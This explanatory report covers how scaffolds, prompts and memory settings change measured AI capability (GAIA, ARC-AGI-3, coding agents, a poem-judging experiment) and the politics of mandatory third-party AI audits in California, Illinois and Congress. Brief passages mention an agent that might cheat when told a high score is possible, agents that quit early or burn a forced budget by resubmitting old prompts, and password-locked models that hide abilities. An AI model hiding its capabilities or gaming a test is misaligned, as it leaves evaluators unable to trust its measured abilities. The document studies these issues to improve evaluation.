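| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, had the widest gap of all at Level 2. It scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with separate roles. Starace concludes that the prediction failed and that the elicitation gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

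The prediction did well at Level 1, though. Its failure at Level 2 also depends heavily on Opus, since the average gap there was 17 points for the three flagship models and 24 for the two smaller Claude models. The choice of scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5 at either level.

Opus scored 83% at Level 1 with ReAct, which left less room for improvement, but this explains only part of its small gap there. Starace's statistical model, which pools both levels, estimates that separate roles multiplied Opus's odds of success by about 3.3. That would raise a score of 83% by 11 points, but the actual gap was 3 points. The two planning scaffolds probably helped Opus more on harder questions, as the reply to the argument would predict.

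### How solid the 28 points are

The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor, so some of Opus's gain may have come from the tools. Starace's estimates of how much each planning scaffold helped Opus are nearly the same. Gemini's scores are better evidence that a scaffold's structure matters. With the same tools, Gemini scored 86% at Level 2 when it planned first and 75% with separate roles.

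Starace also planned 6,255 runs but completed 5,907, leaving half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level incomplete. The main cause was an error message from Anthropic's web-fetching tool that the software couldn't read. The error mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the planning scaffolds at Level 2. If the crashed runs count as failures, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out is fairer to the model, but the questions that made the fetching tool fail may have been harder than average.

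Finally, Starace had meant to leave the models' reasoning mode on but ran them without it to control costs. A model that reasons before it acts may plan on its own, and a scaffold that forces it to plan would then add less. A careful tester would have turned reasoning on, and might have found smaller gaps than Starace did.

### Telling the agent that a high score is possible

In another experiment from June 2026, a small outside team had Claude Opus 4.6 write prompts for a weaker model that composed poems. A hidden judge, also a model, scored the poems, and Opus had to work out from the scores which qualities the judge favored. The limit on how many scores Opus could request ranged from 100 to 10,000, and Opus used a smaller share of its allowance as the limit rose.

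The team roughly doubled the scores at every budget by combining two general methods. The first was a prompt saying that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, with some advice on testing ideas. In the second, whenever an agent submitted its work, the software replaced that agent with a fresh one that had the old files and a summary from its predecessor. With GPT-5.5 instead of Opus, adding only a sentence about what was possible raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the team's scale.

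Pressing the agent to do more was much less effective. In one version, the software answered every submission by telling the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with the largest budget, the agent eventually said it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half its marks left on average. In another version, the agent couldn't finish until it had used 95% of its marks, so it wasted them by resubmitting old prompts in large batches. A long prompt urging the agent to really try made no difference, and neither did a manager agent that divided the budget among helpers.

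None of the successful methods required inside knowledge of Claude or GPT-5.5. The team still had to find them by trial and error, because it could not easily tell in advance whether "work harder" or "a high score is possible" would work better.

However, the sentence that worked so well drew on knowledge of the task. The team knew that high scores were achievable, but someone testing whether a new model can do something for the first time doesn't know whether success is possible. The tester could still tell the model that it is, but if it isn't, the model might waste its budget or look for a way to cheat.

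The experiment covered only five judges and one kind of task, so the doubling may not carry over to hacking or biology. The result still suggests a weakness in automated search, since an optimiser that stops early will miss improvements it could have found.

### Coding scaffolds that differ mainly in cost

Other comparisons show much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three public coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. METR found a similar result when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex.

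The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with one using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. Agents in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while those in OpenHands-SDK tended to use up their turns checking their work.

Every run had a 15-minute limit, but Vats and Golev deliberately kept each scaffold's other budget controls, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. Two scaffolds stopped after 40 turns, and the third had no turn limit. If the researchers had capped tokens instead, as AISI does, a wasteful scaffold would probably have scored lower as well as costing more.

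The study was also too small to detect modest differences reliably, since a difference of eight percentage points on 50 tasks is only four tasks. And all three scaffolds were finished products whose builders had presumably already fixed the worst failures.

### 70% or 100% on the same benchmark

The gap is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one.

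The two setups differ in what information they keep available to the model. The standard one works the same way for every company's models and lets the model choose notes to carry forward. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long record instead of deleting the oldest parts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the earlier Astra model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

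| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly mattered on the adapted setup. On the standard setup, a tester who chose low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort level.

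Better models do better with the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually compact and recorded rules and plans in a shorthand it had made up. The model was thus providing some of the memory that a scaffold would otherwise provide. But the adapted setup still added about 30 points to the score of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

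That gap has to close as standard scores approach 100%, but this will partly reflect how easy the games have become. ARC Prize is working on a harder benchmark that it hopes to launch in early 2027.

### Who did the adapting

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees describe being puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on puzzle games. They worked out what was wrong by reading some of its attempts. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

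GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings turned on, one to keep its reasoning and one for compaction. It also used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

This is some of the better evidence that inside experience is valuable. ARC Prize had already published an analysis of GPT-5.5's shortcomings on these games. OpenAI's staff at first had a similar impression of GPT-5.6 Sol, but they knew that OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning. They had also seen another public benchmark give low scores because its software discarded that reasoning.

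Still, this was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and OpenAI has now explained it on a single web page. Anyone using OpenAI's current programming interface could turn on the same settings. ARC Prize had also left out company-specific features so that it could compare all models under the same conditions.

Talking with the developer hadn't solved the problem quickly. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet says there had been "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models, especially on compaction. He welcomed the company "starting to figure out the answer", which suggests that OpenAI's staff hadn't known the answer either.

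Outsiders found other ways around the memory problem. Faisal says that Alexis Fox and colleagues won ARC Prize's paper competition with a method that gives the model a complete history of the game and lets it search that history with code. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two scores may come from different sets of games.

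A high score with a special scaffold can also reflect the skill of the people who built the scaffold. The Decoder describes a test in which Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold included a strategy that people had devised for the first game. Chollet therefore objects to scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no hints about the game, so Astra's 100% is good evidence of what the model can do.

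### Why the results differ

The length of the task accounts for much of the disagreement. On ARC-AGI-3 and in the poem experiment, the agent had to learn from a long series of attempts, so forgetting or giving up early hurt its results badly. Vats and Golev's runs lasted 15 minutes at most, and no task required the agent to remember what it had learned on an earlier one. GAIA questions fall in between. All five of Starace's models had a wider gap at Level 2 than at Level 1, although Haiku's was only one point wider.

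The gain from better elicitation also depends on the starting setup. Vats and Golev compared three finished scaffolds with each other, while OpenAI's staff compared a setup that discarded the model's reasoning with one that kept it. Automated search similarly produces large gains when it starts from a poor scaffold and almost none when it starts from a good one. A tester who already uses a decent public scaffold may gain only a few points by switching to another, but one who has unknowingly used a setup that severely impairs the model may get a score 80 points too low.

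It is also easier to get a good score from a strong model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open-weight model running on a single graphics processor. Its agents kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, and its developers compressed the model and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many choices working together rather than a single trick. Some of that effort went into fitting the model onto limited hardware. By contrast, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, tripled after OpenAI's staff changed two settings.

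### Simple fixes that someone has to think of

Most of these gains came from methods anyone could have tried. Starace used a default scaffold and two simple alternatives, and the poem team used a few sentences and a way to restart the agent. Only the ARC-AGI-3 settings came from a developer's staff, and using them requires no special skill.

Choosing the right simple method is harder. Better models have made some old tricks unnecessary, but a tester still has to notice when an agent has lost its memory or stopped with half its budget left. As an easy precaution, Starace suggests running at least one other scaffold on the same tasks to see whether the score changes. This can reveal a problem even if the tester doesn't know the cause.

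OpenAI's employees looked for a fault because 7.8% seemed too low for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider could have suspected the same, since the model had already finished the game Pokémon FireRed on a public stream.

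## Industry claims about auditor competence in the debate over mandatory testing

If outsiders can learn most of what they need to elicit a model's abilities, a law requiring outside testing of AI developers' models could work. American lawmakers have argued over such laws since 2024, when California's governor vetoed a bill that included third-party audits. Trade associations have since opposed several other bills, arguing that competent auditors barely exist. They mostly did not mean that people can learn to test models properly only by working at a developer, although the two claims sound similar.

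### Checking the plan or testing the model

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law or its own published safety plan requires, whereas a capability test measures what the model can do.

Suppose a developer's plan promises to run 100 hacking tasks before each release and to add safeguards if the model solves at least 50. The staff use a plain scaffold, the model solves 40, and the company releases it without the safeguards. A compliance auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff and correctly reports that the company followed its plan. Then a tester with a better scaffold gets the model to solve 75 of the same tasks, which shows that it needed the safeguards.

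A compliance auditor needs to be good at examining records and internal controls, and to know enough about AI to understand them. Elicitation skill would hardly help, because it isn't the auditor's job to raise the model's test score.

Some bills also call for an outsider to judge whether the plan itself is adequate. That outsider should notice that the plan doesn't cover how hard the staff must try, and might suspect that 40 is too low. This takes some experience with elicitation, or the judgment to hire someone who has it.

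### The trade associations in 2025

In July 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed adding compliance audits to SB 53, a bill on the most powerful AI models. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following their own safety plans. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the requirement would have started only in 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

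The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote on 21 August that mandatory audits were premature, and it wasn't sure the field would be ready even by 2030. It argued that companies had few ways to identify a reputable auditor and that auditors had no uniform standards to apply. It also warned that auditors might need access to trade secrets, personal data or the AI system itself, which would create confidentiality and security risks.

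A week earlier, the Business Software Alliance (2025) had opposed AB 1405, a California bill to register AI auditors and regulate their conduct, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and sufficient resources. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations listed the same three gaps in their letter against the bill. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, quotes them as calling the field "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted certified professionals who would keep clients' secrets and face consequences for negligence.

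Only some of the industry's objections are about competence. Even a highly skilled tester would need to see confidential material, so better training wouldn't resolve the complaint about trade secrets. A shortage of resources is also different from a shortage of skill, though it might have the same effect on an audit.

By July 2026, California's legislators had removed audit requirements from four AI bills, including SB 53, which became law without them in 2025. The committee thought the associations' letter might explain why. In its view, there was plenty of interest in AI audits but no framework for determining who could do them, what standards would apply, and who would hold the auditors accountable.

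### OpenAI's own letter

A trade association's letter doesn't necessarily reflect the views of each member. OpenAI gave its own view on 11 August 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to California's governor. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He didn't name SB 53 or any other bill.

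Lehane argued that national frameworks such as CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, had the capacity for testing "that a state simply cannot do". Some of this testing requires sensitive information and national security expertise. The advantage is plausible, since judging whether a model's answer would help to build a weapon may require classified knowledge, but this is a different skill from getting the model to give its best answer.

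The argument is about state governments rather than private auditors. By recommending CAISI, OpenAI also accepted that people outside the company can run sophisticated tests on its models, wherever they learned how. This position is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a developer's own staff can test properly.

### Elicitation doesn't come up

Neither OpenAI nor the Business Software Alliance mentioned elicitation in these letters, and it doesn't appear in the passage the committee quotes from the Chamber's letter. Nobody argued that auditors would use poor prompts or scaffolds, or score models too low.

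The associations questioned assessors' competence more directly in 2026, when they opposed SB 813, a California bill to designate qualified AI assessors. The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected that applicants wouldn't need a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. It also said the bill had no meaningful criteria for judging whether an applicant's benchmarks and methods were technically sound. Good validation would include a check on elicitation, but the association didn't mention this. The Chamber doubted that the seven commissioners then proposed in the bill could know enough about health care, finance, transport and other industries, which is a concern about knowledge of where AI is used rather than skill with the models.

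The associations may have had no reason to mention elicitation in 2025, because the audits proposed in SB 53 wouldn't have required auditors to test models. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence of what developers privately think of outsiders' skill. Still, because the letters don't discuss elicitation, they aren't evidence that outsiders can't do it.

### The developers in 2026

In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but that it wasn't yet clear what kind would be appropriate. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for models above a certain amount of training compute. Amodei wanted tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and thought the release of models that failed should be "blocked or reversed". The California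 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the essay at length.

The essay called for capability tests, so the tester's elicitation skill would matter a great deal. The more detailed framework Anthropic published alongside it proposes something closer to an expert review. An outside evaluator would examine the developer's models, read its unredacted risk report and publish an opinion on whether the report was right. The evaluator could also question the developer and get reasonable answers, as METR did with OpenAI.

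OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires annual compliance audits of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" and require large developers to hire one. These organizations would report twice a year on whether a developer was obeying the law and taking adequate precautions.

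The two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader framework. In September, Lehane announced that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including its independent audits. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

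Lehane's two positions are compatible, since OpenAI already preferred federal oversight in 2025. But OpenAI's position had clearly diverged from that of its trade association, the Business Software Alliance. The Alliance was still calling California's voluntary scheme premature three weeks before OpenAI's endorsement, and months after OpenAI had backed mandatory audits in Illinois.

### What each law requires

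| Bill | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders would do | Main skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025, without the proposed audits | Nothing | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Check each year that large developers comply with the law | Auditing records and controls |
| California SB 813 | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Apply for state designation as assessors, whom companies may hire if they wish | Assessing risk, to criteria the state has yet to set |
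| California AB 1405 | Law | Register with the state before offering or conducting AI audits | Depends on the audit |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Audit compliance and assess adequacy twice a year | Auditing, plus judging risk |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill, not enacted | Check each year that developers follow their own plans | Auditing records and controls |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill, not enacted | Judge at least every six months whether plans and safeguards are adequate | Judging risk, including the quality of the developer's tests |

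California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Late amendments had removed the proposed commission from SB 813 and made clear that no company has to hire an assessor. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what assessors must show to qualify. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says AB 1405 is stricter in one way, since it bans unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, and a bill in the New York State Assembly would create "third party verifiers" to check whether developers follow their own plans.

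LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

None of the state laws requires outside testing of what a model can do, so a shortage of people skilled at elicitation is no obstacle to complying with them.

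Adequacy assessments under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are a harder case. The bill defines acceptable mitigation by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which nobody can judge without knowing what the model can do. A verifier would have access to the developer's systems, and applicants for a licence would have to describe the benchmarks and methods they planned to use. But the bill doesn't require verifiers to run their own capability tests, so a verifier could accept the developer's results. If the developer's staff had elicited the model's capabilities badly, as Meta's staff did in 2024, the assessment would repeat their mistake.

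### Sincere or convenient

The AI industry's complaint that auditing is an immature field has substance, whatever the motives behind it, and people who want audits mostly agree with it. The committee that proposed SB 53's audits called the auditing industry "nascent". The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, wrote that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, and notes that it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

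The Business Software Alliance's conclusions are less convincing, because a legislature that accepted them all could not start with either mandatory audits or a system for designating assessors. In 2025 the group opposed mandatory audits partly because there were no good ways to choose a qualified auditor. In 2026 it opposed a system for designating qualified assessors partly because California hadn't yet decided which uses of AI needed audits.

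The association responds that standards should come from international bodies such as ISO, not from individual states. ISO and its partner organisation have published more than 20 standards related to AI, and companies that sell software everywhere have good reason to want one set of rules. But waiting for an international consensus would delay audits for an unknown time, which would benefit companies that don't want them.

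In place of audits, the association recommends that companies assess their own products. But if there are no agreed standards for examining an AI model, a company's employees lack them too. Employees know the model better than outside auditors do and can keep its secrets, but they have more reason to report a low score. Self-assessment doesn't guarantee competence either, since Google DeepMind and Meta both published scores that later testers far exceeded.

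The industry's interests also vary. The Business Software Alliance's members include EY, a large accounting firm that could profit from AI audits. OpenAI and Anthropic might prefer one federal system to fifty state ones, and Lehane's 2025 letter asked for that kind of simplification. A company also risks fairly little by supporting audits of its own plan, because it writes the plan. Anthropic would risk more under Amodei's proposal, since a tester's result could stop a release.

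### Getting the practice

Auditors need clients to gain experience. The Business Software Alliance wanted SB 813 to require a record of "comparable engagements", but very few organisations have been able to assess a frontier developer. SB 53's audit requirement would have guaranteed auditors a market and given them more than four years to prepare for it. After legislators removed the requirement, people had less reason to start audit firms, which made the claim that few such firms exist more likely to remain true.

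This problem is worse for compliance auditing than for elicitation. Auditors can practise checking a company's internal controls only if the company lets them in, but anyone can practise elicitation on released models, as Palisade and the hobbyists did. Outsiders still need a developer's help to learn how to fine-tune its closed models, work with an unfinished version or question its post-training staff. The lack of a mandate has made those parts of elicitation harder to learn, but it can't have stopped people from learning the rest.

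For the same reason, compliance audits wouldn't produce many good elicitors. An auditor who spends five years in Illinois checking whether developers kept their promises will become good at that kind of checking. Auditors might learn something about elicitation if they read the developers' complete test logs. But the FRONTIER Act would let a developer make them read on its premises and forbid them to copy material or take notes. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, but the auditors would leave with only what they could remember.

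The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to use them. Adequacy assessments would become compulsory one year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. This avoids forcing companies to hire assessors who don't exist. It also means the assessments would never start if nobody met the licensing standard, so companies would gain from an impossibly high one. Congress's watchdog would report every year on how many verifiers there were and what was keeping others out, which should at least make that outcome hard to hide.

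Under SB 813, the developer would choose and hire its own verifier. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, favours a competitive market in which verifiers keep improving their methods. But competition may not reward better elicitation, because a tester who elicits badly finds fewer dangerous capabilities and gives the client a cleaner report. The FRONTIER Act bans developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result, and SB 813 has a similar rule for its assessors, but a developer can still hire someone else next time.

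The FRONTIER Act would, however, let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. The government could also order a second assessment to check the first one's findings. This would probably catch more bad elicitation than waiting for a disaster, provided that the second verifier was better than the first. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless they had caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct. Negligence would not be enough, although the Chamber of Commerce had wanted auditors to face legal consequences for it.

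### Who would count as qualified

The laws and bills are much more precise about independence than about skill. SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who took part. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the California law, which requires the state to consider whether an assessor has staff with "sufficient technical expertise" but doesn't define "sufficient". The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers' employees will help decide what their future assessors need to know.

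Anthropic's framework doesn't define "qualified" either. It requires the evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer, and it proposes that the government publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and help fund new ones.

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. It would require a compliance auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The bill doesn't require anyone to have worked at a developer, so these experts could come from METR or a university as well as from OpenAI or Anthropic.

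Experience at a developer could both help and hurt the verifiers who assess adequacy. Applicants would have to list their staff's technical qualifications, where a few years on a post-training team would help. They would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry as a whole and check their own staff and leaders for ties to it. The bill leaves the details to regulations. If the regulations banned only shares and current contracts, former employees could sell their shares and apply. If they treated recent employment as a tie, verifiers would lose many of the people who know the newest models. Using such people as subcontractors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, wouldn't get around the rule, because subcontractors would face the same conflict-of-interest requirements.

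An earlier version of AB 1405 took a middle course. LegiList's *AB 1405* describes how it restricted auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Such a rule would let someone who had just left Google audit OpenAI immediately. A former OpenAI employee who waited a year to audit the company would keep a general sense of how to do elicitation, but much of their knowledge of particular models would be out of date.

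Regulators could avoid much of this argument by testing applicants' elicitation skills directly. They could give each applicant a password-locked model, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, and measure how much of the hidden ability the applicant recovered in a week. Former developer staff and self-taught testers would take the same exam. The exam would also partly provide the independent validation that the Business Software Alliance asked for. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act requires such an exam, but both would let the regulator add one. Passing would be only a minimum qualification, since ordinary elicitation failures are probably harder to fix than a password lock. Assessors would also have to retake the exam as models changed.
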